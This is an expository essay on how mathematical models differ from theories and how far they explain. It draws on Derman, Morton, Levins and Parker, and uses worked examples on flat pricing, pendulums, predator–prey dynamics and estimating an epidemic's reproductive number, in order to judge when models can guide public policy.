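# Mathematical models as partial explanations, and when to trust them for public policy

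## What a mathematical model is and how it differs from a theory

A mathematical model is a simplified mathematical representation of some part of the world that people use to reason about it. Epidemiologists use models to reason about how an infection spreads, climate scientists about how the atmosphere warms, and economists about how prices and jobs respond to a tax. Governments act on the results in all these fields. A model usually explains one aspect of what people observe and leaves out the rest, a point on which the philosopher Adam Morton built an account of explanation. It can therefore fit the available data well and still mislead a government that relies on it. Officials have to judge case by case whether a model is good enough to guide a public decision, and to do that they need to know what sort of thing a model is.

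### Pricing a flat

A very simple model comes from Derman (2010), in *Metaphors, Models & Theories*. Emanuel Derman trained as a physicist and later headed the Quantitative Strategies group at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Suppose that someone wants to estimate the price of a seven-room flat on Park Avenue in New York, and knows only the market price of a typical two-room flat in Battery Park City, another part of Manhattan. Most people would divide the price of the small flat by its floor area, multiply the result by the floor area of the large flat, and then make rough corrections for location, park views, light and facilities. As a formula:

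estimated price = (price per square foot × floor area) + corrections

If the two-room flat has 800 square feet and costs $800,000, the price per square foot is $1,000. A Park Avenue flat of 2,500 square feet then comes out at $2.5 million before corrections. (These figures are only for illustration.)

A model's target is the part of the world it stands for, in this example the market value of the Park Avenue flat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* calls this the "target system". The price per square foot is a parameter, a number in a model's equations that someone must measure, assume or fit. Calibration means choosing parameters so that the model's output matches known data, which here consist of one sale in Battery Park City. Applying the calibrated model to a bigger flat in a different neighbourhood is extrapolation, because it goes beyond those data.

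Two features of the example recur in much larger models. First, the calibrated number combines several influences. As Derman points out, the price per square foot reflects not only the cost of building but also the flat's exposure, the quality of its construction and its neighbourhood, and nobody can separate these influences using that figure alone. Second, the calibrated model reproduces the price of the two-room flat exactly, but this is no evidence for the model, because the same method would match any flat at any price.

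The risk comes from extrapolating. If buyers on Park Avenue pay $1,300 per square foot, the estimate is $750,000 too low before corrections, and measuring the Battery Park City flat more carefully would not reveal the error. Derman describes calibration as "fitting a wrong model to the only world we know" and then extrapolating or interpolating from it. Derman adds that the danger shrinks as the model comes closer to the way the world behaves.

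The rule is still useful. Financial firms mostly use models in the same way, to rank similar assets on a single scale and to estimate unknown prices from known ones. A trader using the Black–Scholes model, for example, works out the value of an option (a right to buy or sell a share at a set price) from the known prices of the share and a riskless bond. Derman regards such estimates as very helpful starting points, to which the user adds judgement about what the model leaves out.

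### Derman's contrast

Derman distinguishes models from theories. In his account, a theory describes what a thing is, in its own terms. A model compares the thing with something people already understand better, so it can show only what the thing is "partially like". For example, financial economists who use the efficient market model treat stock prices as if they spread like smoke through a room, a comparison that is reasonable only in some respects. By contrast, Derman thinks it would be odd to say that light behaves like Maxwell's equations, the nineteenth-century laws of electricity and magnetism, because in his view light is what those equations describe.

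Derman's favourite theory is Paul Dirac's 1928 theory of the electron. Dirac wanted an equation consistent with both quantum mechanics and special relativity, and the one he found had four solutions. Two matched the electron as physicists knew it, negatively charged and with two possible spin states. The other two had negative energy, which made no obvious sense. Dirac took them seriously because the equation worked so well for the familiar electron. He proposed that empty space is full of negative-energy electrons, and that when light knocks one out, the hole left behind behaves exactly like an electron with positive charge. Carl Anderson discovered this particle, the positron, in 1932. Dirac's theory had predicted it without being fitted to observations of positrons, since nobody had yet identified one, and the price-per-square-foot model has had no comparable success.

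Derman argues that finance has no genuine theories. Value is more subjective than heat or pressure. An experimenter can toss a coin many times under nearly the same conditions, but economists have very few isolated economies on which to repeat an experiment. People in an economy also learn from what happened last time, so next year's credit market does not start from the same conditions as last year's. According to an Institute of Mathematical Statistics review of his later book, Derman attributes the widespread shock at the failure of quantitative models in the 2007 mortgage crisis to people confusing models with theories.

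The philosopher Mary Hesse gave a more exact account of "partially like" in 1963. *Cultures of Modelling* (Gelfert 2019) explains that she sorted a model's properties by whether its target shares them. Gas molecules have momentum and collide, as billiard balls do, but they don't have colours. Hesse used the term "neutral analogy" for the properties that nobody yet knows to be shared or not, and these are where a model can lead to discoveries or mistakes. Both flats have a floor area that buyers pay for, but only one has the park view. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether a large flat on Park Avenue fetches the same price per square foot as a small one downtown, which belongs to the neutral analogy.

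Derman's contrast between models and theories is a useful warning but a poor test for telling them apart. Derman calls an account a theory if it does without analogy, whether or not it has passed any tests. Derman therefore counts Spinoza's seventeenth-century account of the emotions, which derives love, envy and cruelty from pleasure, pain and desire, as a theory. Someone choosing a policy would want to know how well such an account had stood up to evidence, and they could not learn this from the absence of analogy. Analogy is also common in the history of theories. Gelfert recalls that Christiaan Huygens developed the wave theory of light in 1678 by analogy with sound, and Derman concedes that Dirac's sea of electrons began as a metaphor. Derman's examples of theories are also not quite as free of gaps as the contrast requires. Derman says that there is almost no gap between Newton's laws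 and what they describe, yet those laws fail for bodies moving at close to the speed of light.

A name also doesn't show whether something is a model or a theory. Derman considers the Standard Model of particle physics, which covers the smallest known particles and the forces between them, a theory despite its name. Frigg (2022), in *Models and Theories*, likewise treats this use of "model" as a synonym for "theory" and sets it aside.

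### What scientists mean by the two words

Daniela Bailer-Jones, a philosopher of science, asked working scientists what they thought a model was. She was suspicious of philosophical accounts of models that had no contact with scientific practice, according to *Daniela Bailer-Jones*, a profile by the Center for Philosophy of Science at the University of Pittsburgh. For *Scientists' Thoughts on Scientific Models* (2002), she analysed nine interviews with scientists in the United Kingdom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which describes the interviewees as physicists, identifies four quite different views in their answers.

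In practice, scientists often clearly distinguish models from theories. This is hard to reconcile with the view that there is no substantive difference between them.

Frigg rejects the view that a model becomes a theory as the evidence for it grows, because we need to know what something is before we ask how strongly the evidence supports it. The pricing rule, for example, might perform well on a thousand sales in Manhattan. An estate agent would then have good reason to rely on it there, but it would still contain no general principles about why people pay what they pay. Everyday speech gives the view some support, since "it's just a model" usually marks a claim as tentative. But people also dismiss speculation as "just a theory", so in this usage both words express little more than the speaker's confidence.

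Models and theories both rely on idealisation, the deliberate omission or distortion of something to make them simpler to use. Physicists who apply the standard theory of fluids, for instance, treat air and water as continuous substances, although both consist of molecules. A view closer to Derman's, that models contain simplifications and omissions while theories are accurate and complete, is therefore correct only about models.

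Finally, some interviewees said that theories are more general than models, and that modelling means applying a general theory to a specific case. This fits much of what physicists do, but generality comes in degrees, and no natural point separates theories from models. Newton's law of gravitation covers more cases than a model of the solar system, which covers more than a model of the Moon's orbit.

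Nine interviews are too few to show how common each opinion is among scientists, but they do show that competent users of models disagree about what the word "model" means. This matters when an adviser tells a minister that a result is "only a model" or has "solid theory" behind it. The interviews also suggest that the disagreement does little harm inside science. *The Ample Modelling Mind*, Suárez's review of Bailer-Jones's posthumous book, reports that modellers often know that their models are tentative, incomplete and even fictitious, but accept them whether or not they expect a fuller theory to follow.

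### How models and theories relate

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers treated models as accessories to theories. Rudolf Carnap thought that a model was at best useful for teaching or suggesting ideas, and that physicists could apply a theory successfully without one. Richard Braithwaite called models a convenient way of thinking about the structure of a theory. According to Suárez, the physicist Pierre Duhem had earlier denied that mechanical models helped even with discovery, and credited the discoveries to reasoning about the underlying theories.

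Physics offers good examples for this position. Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, applies to every moving body of ordinary size and speed, but nobody can calculate anything from it without first deciding which forces are at work. To model a pendulum, a physicist treats the bob as a single point, gives the string no mass, ignores the air, and takes gravity and the pull of the string as the only forces. For small swings the law then yields

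T = 2π√(L/g)

where T is the time of one full swing, L is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. A pendulum one metre long should take about two seconds. A physicist can find L with a ruler and g by dropping a weight, so the prediction requires no calibration to the pendulum's own swing. That is the reverse of the situation with the flats, where the only parameter comes from a sale price.

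A theory does not by itself determine the model. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that the main theories of physics consist of abstract concepts, such as force, and that physicists must replace these with something concrete before a theory describes any actual system. They usually do so for a simplified scene, such as two perfectly uniform spheres in otherwise empty space in place of the Sun and the Earth. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on estimating the risk of very unlikely disasters, also separates theories from models. To estimate the probability of an impact between bodies, an analyst combines a theory with observations of the bodies' positions, velocities and masses to construct a model, and then performs calculations on the model. The same theory allows many different models of the same problem, so a sound theory does not guarantee a sound model.

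Other models have no theory behind them at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators. The model consists of two equations for how these numbers change over time:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − my

The prey multiply at rate a when left alone, and the predators die off at rate m when they have nothing to eat. The product xy stands for how often the two meet. These meetings reduce the number of prey at a rate set by b and increase the number of predators at a rate set by c. In this model, the two populations generally rise and fall in cycles. When prey are plentiful, the predators increase until prey become scarce, and then the predators starve and the prey recover.

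The modellers built the model using only common-sense assumptions about hunting and the mathematics of differential equations, without deriving it from any theory of population growth or predation. It does not describe any actual population accurately, but ecologists have used it as a starting point for more realistic work. The simplest epidemic models have the same form, with new infections depending on the number of people who can catch a disease multiplied by the number who have it.

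The difference between the pendulum model and the predator–prey model matters considerably for policy. Newton's law has passed tests on planets, tides and projectiles, and those results also lend some support to a model of a pendulum. The Lotka–Volterra equations have almost no support of this kind, so the evidence for using them on a particular population of foxes and rabbits has to come largely from studying foxes and rabbits.

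Most models that matter to governments don't fit either description neatly. In *Models as Mediators*, a 1999 collection, the economist and historian Mary Morgan and the philosopher Margaret Morrison proposed that models stand between theories and the world and are partly independent of both. In a 2018 interview with The British Academy, Morgan recalled that philosophers had until then regarded models as ways of capturing the essence of a theory. The research group behind the book looked instead at what scientists did, and found that they treated models as objects in their own right, to manipulate, extend and use in arguments. Morgan said models are "at angles to both" theory and world, so scientists can use them to question either.

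Climate models are a standard example. To build one, scientists combine fluid dynamics (for the motion of air and water), thermodynamics (for heat) and electromagnetism (for radiation). None of these is a theory of the climate, and none specifies how to combine it with the others. The modellers must also add approximations and detailed knowledge of materials that the theories do not supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that in cases this complex, it can become unclear where the model ends and the theory begins.

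An estimate that combines several respected theories can still depend on assumptions about how they fit together, which belong to none of the theories themselves. *Probing the Improbable* gives the example of estimating the risk that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole. The estimate requires quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the force that binds quarks together), relativity, and Stephen Hawking's theory of black hole radiation, along with assumptions for combining them. Each additional theory or model usually adds ways for the argument to be wrong.

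A model can even conflict with the theory behind it. Quantum chromodynamics is the fundamental theory for the atomic nucleus, but it is too difficult to use directly, so physicists work with simpler models that are, strictly speaking, inconsistent with it. These models give them results they could not get otherwise, but they do not fully understand how the models and the theory fit together.

### A difference of degree

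How closely models depend on theory also varies by field. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) finds that models in physics are closely tied to fundamental theories, whereas modelling in the higher-level sciences is often largely independent of theory. Theories can still matter there as background, as evolutionary theory does in biology. This agrees with Derman's complaint about finance, but suggests that finance is an extreme case of a common pattern rather than an exception.

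Derman's contrast between models and theories is therefore better treated as a scale. For judging policy models, a theory is a set of general principles that scientists intend to hold across many cases and have tested across them. A model represents one target or one kind of target, and its builders add their own choices to whatever theory they use. The pendulum model is near the theory end, because nearly everything in it apart from a few simplifications comes from principles with a long record elsewhere. Price per square foot is near the other end, with one calibrated number and almost no principles. Climate models fall in between. Analogy is still a reasonable sign of a model, and Suárez notes that Bailer-Jones also found analogies and metaphors essential to models and comparatively absent from theories. But Huygens's theory of light drew on an analogy with sound, so analogy does not reliably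 separate the two.

The best-known remark about models comes from the British statistician George Box, who wrote in 1976 that all models are wrong and later added that some are useful. The remark is true if "wrong" means "not exact in every respect", but by that standard the pendulum model and the pricing rule are both wrong, so the remark doesn't help us choose between them. David Cox, another British statistician, objected in 1995 that calling all models wrong is unhelpful, since simplification is part of what a model is. *Comment: The Importance of Jeffreys's Legacy* (2010) offers a more productive reading. It starts from the question of how far people who use a statistical model are making scientific claims at all, and takes Box's remark as encouragement to separate a model's essential features, which represent such claims, from its inessential ones.

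On that reading, parts of a single model can fall at different points on the scale, just as whole models can. One equation in a climate model may express the conservation of energy, while another contains a number that the modellers adjusted until the output looked right. Asking whether the whole model is "theory" or "just a model" hides this difference, which is usually what an official most needs to know.

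The physicist Rudolf Peierls observed in 1980 that models serve different purposes and vary in nature accordingly. Governments use them mainly to forecast, for instance how many hospital beds an epidemic will fill; to compare options, such as closing schools against closing workplaces; and to justify choices to the public, as they did in the first wave of Covid-19. Tarran (2023), in *I would like modellers to be less ambitious in developing monster models*, reports that Andrea Saltelli, co-editor of *The Politics of Modelling*, remembers models of infections, hospitalisations and deaths dominating the nightly television news at that time, with politicians pointing to the charts.

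## Finding what a model explains and what it leaves out

A model may explain only one feature of an epidemic, such as why cases are rising at all, even when its curve fits the recorded cases. Officials therefore need a way to describe explanations that are imperfect but still worth having, and Morton tried to provide one in *Mathematical Modelling and Contrastive Explanation*. Philosophers had mostly sorted explanations into genuine ones and failures. Morton wanted to describe how a flawed explanation falls short, since sometimes it is the best available.

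### Models that depend on a theory

Morton's account covers models that scientists attach to a theory to get results from it. He calls these models subsidiary. A subsidiary model yields explanations and predictions that the theory cannot yield alone, but it explains nothing without the theory, and it is not confirmed when its predictions come true.

A theory may need this help because it leaves something unspecified. Microeconomics holds that every person has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each option according to how much the person wants it, but does not specify the function. An economist has to supply one to make a prediction. In other cases the theory is complete but its equations are too hard to solve, as with the atomic nucleus. Engineers often replace the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion with simpler ones for this reason.

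Morton noticed that when a model's predictions are right, scientists give much of the credit to the theory behind it, because the theory was close enough to the facts for somebody to build a working model from it. But when the predictions are wrong, they blame the model first, and they blame the theory only if every attempt to build a working model fails.

The claim that the model itself gains no support is probably too strong. In a footnote, Morton credits Colin Howson and Peter Urbach with a probabilistic justification, in which the model's probability starts and stays at zero while the combination of model and theory becomes more probable. This cannot be right as stated, because a combination can never be more probable than either of its parts. The claim that matters for policy is weaker and still holds, namely that a good fit is poor evidence for numbers someone chose to produce it, as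 with the price per square foot.

Morton's other term, inhomogeneity, refers to features of a model that vary so arbitrarily from case to case that they are hard to interpret physically. His main example is a model of turbulent flow with about a dozen adjustable parameters. With the right values, it can predict quite complicated flows, such as those in a pipe that is much rougher on one side than on the other. Beyond a certain range of speeds and viscosities, the predictions fail and the modellers must find new values, which may be very different from the old ones. They have no formula for finding these values and no assurance that they have found the best ones, so it would be rash to treat the values as properties of the fluid.

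Economists face a similar difficulty with utility functions. The same person may pay to avoid a risk by insuring a house and pay to take one by making a speculative investment. Economists usually fit a separate function to each kind of choice. Morton had the impression that they thought the few attempts to derive both from a single function were misguided.

He also discusses catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that represents sudden changes as drops over the edge of a folded surface. Enthusiasts applied it to capsizing ships, changes of mood and prison riots. Many different surfaces can reproduce the same sudden changes, and a modeller who considers a slightly wider range of conditions may need a completely different surface.

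Inhomogeneity comes in degrees. Nancy Cartwright argued that quantum mechanics often gives physicists no rule for choosing the function that represents a system's total energy, so they rely on analogy and experience. Morton replied that this overestimates physicists' current freedom, because they share a tradition, which he calls a "cookbook", for making the choice. If modellers follow a cookbook that narrows their choices in advance, their numbers deserve more trust than if they took whatever fitted.

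An epidemic model would be inhomogeneous in Morton's sense if its builders had to refit the contact rate every two weeks. The model might fit each two-week period closely, but nobody could treat the contact rate as a fact about the population that would hold in later periods.

### This rather than that

Morton's remedy is to ask which aspect of the outcome an explanation explains, rather than how good it is overall. He adopts Fred Dretske and Alan Garfinkel's idea that explaining something means showing why it happened in one way rather than another, which philosophers call contrastive explanation. Morton uses the term "contrast space" for the alternatives that could have happened but did not.

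He illustrates the idea with an invented device that takes a number as its input and produces three outputs in succession:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Output 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Output 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Morton's formula for these data has two parameters, A and B. Written out for each output, it amounts to:

output 1 = 2 × input

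output 2 = 2A + B

output 3 = 2A

No single choice of A and B fits the whole table. Inputs 1 and 2 require A = 1 and B = 1, while inputs 3 and 4 require A = 1 and B = 2. But output 2 is larger than output 3 for every input, and the formula guarantees this for any positive B. A rival formula with separate free numbers for outputs 2 and 3 could fit the table equally well, but it would also allow output 3 to be larger.

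Only Morton's formula could therefore explain why output 2 is larger than output 3 rather than smaller. Neither formula explains why input 3 gives 4 rather than 5 as its second output, because someone chose the parameters to make it 4. Morton's formula explains the pattern only if we have some reason to think that it reflects how the device works. Otherwise, it is only a convenient summary of the table.

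Morton arranges these possibilities in grades. At the bottom, there is no reason to connect the model with the causes of the data, and the model amounts to "a rather suggestive database". Higher up, the model explains the pattern but not the particular values. At the top, scientists also know what determines the parameters, so they can explain both. Explanations between these last two grades, which Morton describes as wide but not deep, account for the values without ruling out others. Suppose two people quarrel at two o'clock because one resents the other's bossiness and the other cannot help teasing. In a sense this explains the quarrel at two o'clock, but it does not explain why they quarrelled then rather than at four.

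The grades are hard to apply because, for models with adjustable parameters, Morton gives almost the same condition for explaining the pattern alone as for the intermediate grade: something physically real determines the parameters, although nobody can specify it. The question behind the grades is more useful than the grades and doesn't require a scale: what does the model explain, and as opposed to what? Morton went on to discuss the trustworthiness of models in a 1993 paper.

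### One growth curve, two answers

In an epidemic, the contrast can determine the policy. Suppose new cases grow at a rate of r = 0.2 per day, doubling about every three and a half days, and an average of T = 5 days pass between a person's infection and the infections they cause. Officials want to know the reproductive number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. To stop the growth, they must bring that average down to one, which means preventing a share 1 − 1/R of transmission.

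Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, showed how R follows from the growth rate. Today's new infections come from people who caught the disease one day ago, two days ago and so on. In a growing epidemic, fewer people caught it on those earlier days than today: the number a days ago was e^(−ra) times today's number. Adding up the contributions from all delays gives

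1/R = ∫ e^(−ra) g(a) da

where g(a) describes how common a delay of a days is. The average delay is therefore not enough to calculate R. Someone must also decide how the delays vary around the average.

The simplest epidemic models assume that infectious people recover at a constant rate, however long they have been ill. This implies an exponential distribution of delays, with many short ones and a few very long ones. The integral then equals 1/(1 + rT), so

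R = 1 + rT = 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.0

If every delay lasts exactly five days, the integral equals e^(−rT), so

R = e^(rT) = e^1 ≈ 2.72

The two answers differ because of compounding. With a fixed delay, cases multiply by R every five days, so R must equal the growth factor over five days, which is 2.72. When delays vary, the quick infections start new chains early, which more than makes up for the slow ones, so a smaller R produces the same growth.

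Park, Bolker and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty*, used a formula that covers both cases and those in between:

R = (1 + κrT)^(1/κ)

Here κ measures how much the delays vary. It is the square of their standard deviation divided by the square of their mean, so it equals 1 for exponential delays and approaches 0 for fixed ones. In the example it gives:

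| Variation in delays (κ) | R | Share of transmission to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 2.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 2.49 | 60% |
| 0 (fixed) | 2.72 | 63% |

All four versions produce the same growth curve, so early case data cannot show which is right. A government that assumed exponential delays would aim to prevent half of all transmission. If the delays were fixed, R would fall only to 1.36, and cases would keep doubling about every eleven days.

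In Morton's terms, the model explains why cases are rising rather than falling, because R is above 1 whatever the delays are, but not why R is 2.0 rather than 2.72. Wallinga and Lipsitch also proved that fixed delays give the highest possible R for a given growth rate and average delay. An official who knows only the growth rate and average delay can therefore treat 63% as the maximum, but cannot treat 50% as the minimum.

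Researchers also make these assumptions in practice. Park and colleagues examined seven studies of the Covid-19 outbreak in Wuhan published between 23 and 26 January 2020. All seven treated κ as a known number, with values ranging from 0 to 1. The pooled estimate of R was 3.0, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.6, wider than that of all but one of the individual studies. Uncertainty about the growth rate contributed most to that interval. They also found that the delays matter more as the growth rate becomes better known, so more accurate case counts make this gap more important.

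The size of the discrepancy depends on the growth rate r multiplied by the average delay T. For hepatitis C, Wallinga and Lipsitch take a growth rate of 0.096 per year and an average delay of 20 years, and obtain an R of 2.9 or 6.8, depending on which of the two assumptions they use. Control would then require preventing about 66% or 85% of transmission. For the 1918 influenza pandemic, with a growth rate of 0.20 per day and an average delay of 2.85 days, the same assumptions give 1.57 and 1.77. For influenza they also had actual delays between cases, recorded in a study of Japanese households. Using those data, they obtained an R of 1.73, close to the upper limit of 1.77.

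Collecting data on delays is therefore the obvious remedy, but the data must be used with care. *Network structure induced bias in estimates of intrinsic generation times* points out that the delays people observe in an outbreak differ from those the equation requires, which are the delays in a randomly mixing population where everyone can still catch the disease.

*Appropriate Models for the Management of Infectious Diseases* (Wearing, Rohani and Keeling, 2005) gives a more extreme example. It fitted two models to an influenza outbreak in an English boarding school with 763 people at risk. One model made people infectious as soon as they caught the virus, and the other included a delay before they became infectious. The two curves looked similar, but the estimates of R were 3.74 and 35.9 respectively. The higher estimate is unreliable because it changed considerably with the number of data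 points used in the fit, and the small population accounts for part of the gap. Still, the example shows that a model can appear to fit an outbreak well without giving a reliable estimate of R.

The same growth curve may be enough to assess a different policy. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, distinguish measures that cut transmission by the same proportion throughout an infection, such as a general lockdown, from measures that find and isolate infected people at a steady rate. A proportional measure has to reduce transmission by a factor of R, which depends on the unknown distribution of delays. Steady isolation only has to be faster than the epidemic's growth. In the example, isolating infected people at a rate above 0.2 per day, which means isolating half of them within about three and a half days of infection, would stop the growth under any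 distribution of delays.

That result assumes that isolation starts at the moment of infection and continues at a constant rate, which few real programmes could achieve. Wearing and colleagues modelled isolation that began after a two-day delay in detecting cases. They found that isolation looked more effective in models with exponential infectious periods than in models with more realistic ones, because isolation removes the few very long infections that an exponential model relies on.

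### Omission and distortion

The epidemic model leaves out people's ages. One version also falsely assumes that every delay lasts exactly five days. Philosophers distinguish these two kinds of idealisation, and many models use both. In Aristotelian idealisation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a modeller leaves out the properties that seem irrelevant to the problem. A model of the planets, for example, may give only their positions over time. Galilean idealisation is deliberate distortion, as when a physicist treats the ice on a rink as frictionless.

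Some philosophers hold that omission leaves a true but restricted description. Others, including Cartwright, also call it omission when the modeller neglects a factor that affects the result, so that the model implies something false. The second usage is a useful warning for policy. A model without age groups contains no false statement about children, but anyone who uses it to assess school closures is in effect assuming that children spread the disease as adults do.

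A distortion is less worrying if modellers can remove it and see what changes, as Wallinga and Lipsitch did for influenza when they replaced the assumed delays with recorded ones. The philosopher Ronald Laymon proposed another check: whether a system behaves more like the idealised one as its properties come closer to the ideal. The assumption of fixed delays passes this check because R approaches 2.72 smoothly as the variation in delays shrinks. Wallinga and Lipsitch calculated that the fixed-delay formula overestimates R by less than 5% if the standard deviation of the delays is below 46% of the doubling time, which is about 1.6 days in the example.

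Some idealisations fail this test. In some physical systems, behaviour at the limit differs from behaviour anywhere near it. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice also argue that modellers cannot remove certain distortions without dismantling the whole model.

### How a false model can explain

Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, argues that a model with false assumptions can still explain a result because the false parts concern only what makes no difference to that result. *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, gives his example of Boyle's law, which states that the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays roughly constant at a constant temperature. The standard explanation uses a model in which gas molecules never collide. Real molecules collide all the time, but the collisions make no difference to the rough relationship between pressure and volume,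 so the explanation can leave them out. Strevens calls such distorted details "explanatory irrelevancies", a phrase that *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes in order to argue against his position.

Angela Potochnik and Rice argue that distortions are not always so harmless, since models that succeed in explaining often distort factors that do make a difference. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice traces the disagreement to the assumption, shared by many accounts of modelling, that we can divide a model into accurate and inaccurate parts and match the accurate parts to whatever matters in the world. Rice thinks many models cannot be divided like this.

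The philosopher James Woodward instead holds that an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if the factors behind it had been different. A model can contain falsehoods and still explain an outcome, provided it is right about how changes in the relevant factors would change that outcome.

The epidemic example partly supports both Strevens and Rice. Exponential delays do not affect whether R is above 1, so Strevens can treat them as irrelevant to why cases are rising, but they make a large difference to how far R is above 1. Whether a distortion is harmless therefore depends on which contrast is being explained, and nobody can tell from the assumption alone. Rice's objection also has some force because the assumption that people recover at a constant rate affects the estimate of R and the predicted benefit of isolation, and makes the equations easy to solve. An analyst therefore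 cannot mark it as false and then ignore it.

For policy, Woodward's test is the most useful of the three, because a government considering a measure is asking a "what if" question. The versions with exponential and fixed delays give the same case numbers to date. But if half of all transmission stopped, cases would level off in the version with exponential delays and keep growing in the one with fixed delays. At most one of these predictions can be right, even if both versions explain the past well.

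### Why a more complete model may not help

One response to a model's omissions would be to include everything. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, considered such a model for populations of living things. It might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Computers of the time could not solve the equations, and even a solution would have been too complicated to mean anything to readers. Computers are far more powerful now, but that does not supply the missing measurements or make the result easier to understand.

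Levins argued that modellers cannot maximize generality, realism and precision all at once. Many fishery biologists gave up generality, measuring what mattered for one population in the short term and making precise predictions about it. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism, using general equations such as the Lotka–Volterra model and hoping that the errors would cancel out. Levins himself preferred to give up precision, assuming only that one quantity rises or falls with another and predicting which of two outcomes would be larger. He also looked for results that several different models all produced.

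Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that the three qualities sometimes cannot vary independently, so the trade-off is not necessary. Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, defends Levins against them. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* examines a related trade-off in three case studies and concludes that the best balance depends heavily on context and that there is no strict theoretical limit. Someone judging a policy model needs to know what its builders gave up, and it matters little whether the trade-off is a law or a common tendency. For example, a model that shows only that earlier school closures lower the peak of an epidemic may be quite reliable, but a health ministry cannot use it to work out how many beds to prepare.

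According to Levins, whether a simplification is legitimate depends on the problem. The founders of population genetics knew that environments change, but they assumed a constant one because they wanted to know whether weak natural selection could produce evolution at all. Variation in the strength of selection would have complicated their models without changing the answer. By the 1960s biologists were asking about changing environments, and the same assumption would have removed what they wanted to study.

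Levins also observed that modellers often combine many details into one higher-level quantity, and that nobody can work backwards from it to the details. This applies to R, since an R of 2 could come from many brief contacts or from a few long ones. Limits on large gatherings might work well in one case and poorly in the other, and R alone would not show which case applies.

### Writing down the contrasts

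Morton's question can be turned into a short written exercise. For each thing that the model supposedly explains, the official writes down what happened and the alternative to it, in the form "this rather than that", and then asks whether the model would have ruled out the alternative if the modellers had chosen other values that fit the data equally well. For the growth model, with r and T taken as known, the result looks like this:

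| This | Rather than that | Does the model explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cases are rising | Cases are falling | Yes, since R is above 1 for any distribution of delays |
| Cases double every 3.5 days | Cases double every 7 days | No, since r comes from the case counts themselves |
| R is 2.0 | R is 2.72 | No, since this depends on the assumed delays |
| Halving transmission stops growth | Growth continues more slowly | No, for the same reason |
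| Steady isolation at 0.25 per day stops growth | Growth continues | Yes, if isolation starts at infection |

The wording of the alternative matters because "the model explains the rise in cases" could refer to either of the first two rows, and the model supports only one of them.

The official then lists what the model leaves out. Levins's kinds of imprecision are a good guide: factors with small effects, factors with large but rare effects, relationships whose exact form the modellers left vague, and details that disappear into a combined quantity such as R. Distortions go on a separate list, because each involves a definite false assumption that someone may be able to replace with a better one. In the growth model, the delay distribution is a distortion, while the omissions include age, severity of illness, hospital capacity and any change in how people behave once they hear about the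 epidemic. If a minister asks whether the wards will be full in three weeks, the answer depends on at least three of these omitted factors.

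## Stating what the model must do for the decision

An omission that makes the growth model useless for planning hospital beds does no harm if the minister only wants to know whether cases are rising. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues more generally that evaluators should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether it is true.

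Her main reason is that modellers usually know from the outset that some of their assumptions are false, so trying to confirm or refute the model as a whole makes little sense. Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, who warned in 1994 against claims to have "validated" models, still thought that a good fit with observations partly confirmed a model. Parker considers even this risky, because people who regard a model as confirmed may then trust its other results. With the growth model, for example, they might accept its value of R because it fits the case counts. The narrower claim that a model is adequate for one purpose can be true even if the model is false, and evidence for that claim does not automatically carry over to other purposes.

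In this account, a purpose is a goal. Governments usually have practical goals, such as protecting a region from floods, and they use models to predict or explain things that help achieve them. A purpose can also include a condition on how people achieve the goal. For example, they may want a model to predict correctly for roughly the right reasons, meaning that it accounts for the main factors that determine the outcome. This condition matters for policy because a new measure can change the circumstances in which a model used to predict well.

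### Success once and success reliably

Parker defines adequacy in two ways. In the first, a model is adequate in an instance of use if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since 1950, concludes that they did, and is right. The model was adequate on that occasion, even if the scientist would often be wrong when using it in a similar way to explain other climate changes.

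A model is adequate in a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. In symbols:

Pr(purpose achieved | use of type C) ≥ p

Here C is the type of use and p is the required probability. Parker sets no figure for p, and notes that it can depend on how important the purpose is. Her example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether, within 48 hours, the surge will exceed set danger levels at particular places on the coast. C includes those forecasters, their method and their normal working conditions, which means no power cuts and a climate like today's. A model that is adequate now might therefore not be adequate in a much warmer climate.

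An official who has to decide in advance needs evidence that the model is reliable. Under the definition for a single instance, a coin toss is adequate if it happens to give the right answer, which nobody can know until afterwards. Parker thinks reliable success is unlikely to be luck, unless the type of use is so narrow that it covers only a few cases. Policy decisions often fall under that exception. A government may face only one pandemic of a certain kind in a generation. It can widen the type to include other epidemics, but the additional cases will be less like the present one.

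Parker also distinguishes adequacy in practice from adequacy in principle, which assumes highly competent users, an ideal method and favourable conditions. A ministry needs to know whether a model is adequate in practice, when its own staff use it with the data they can get by the deadline.

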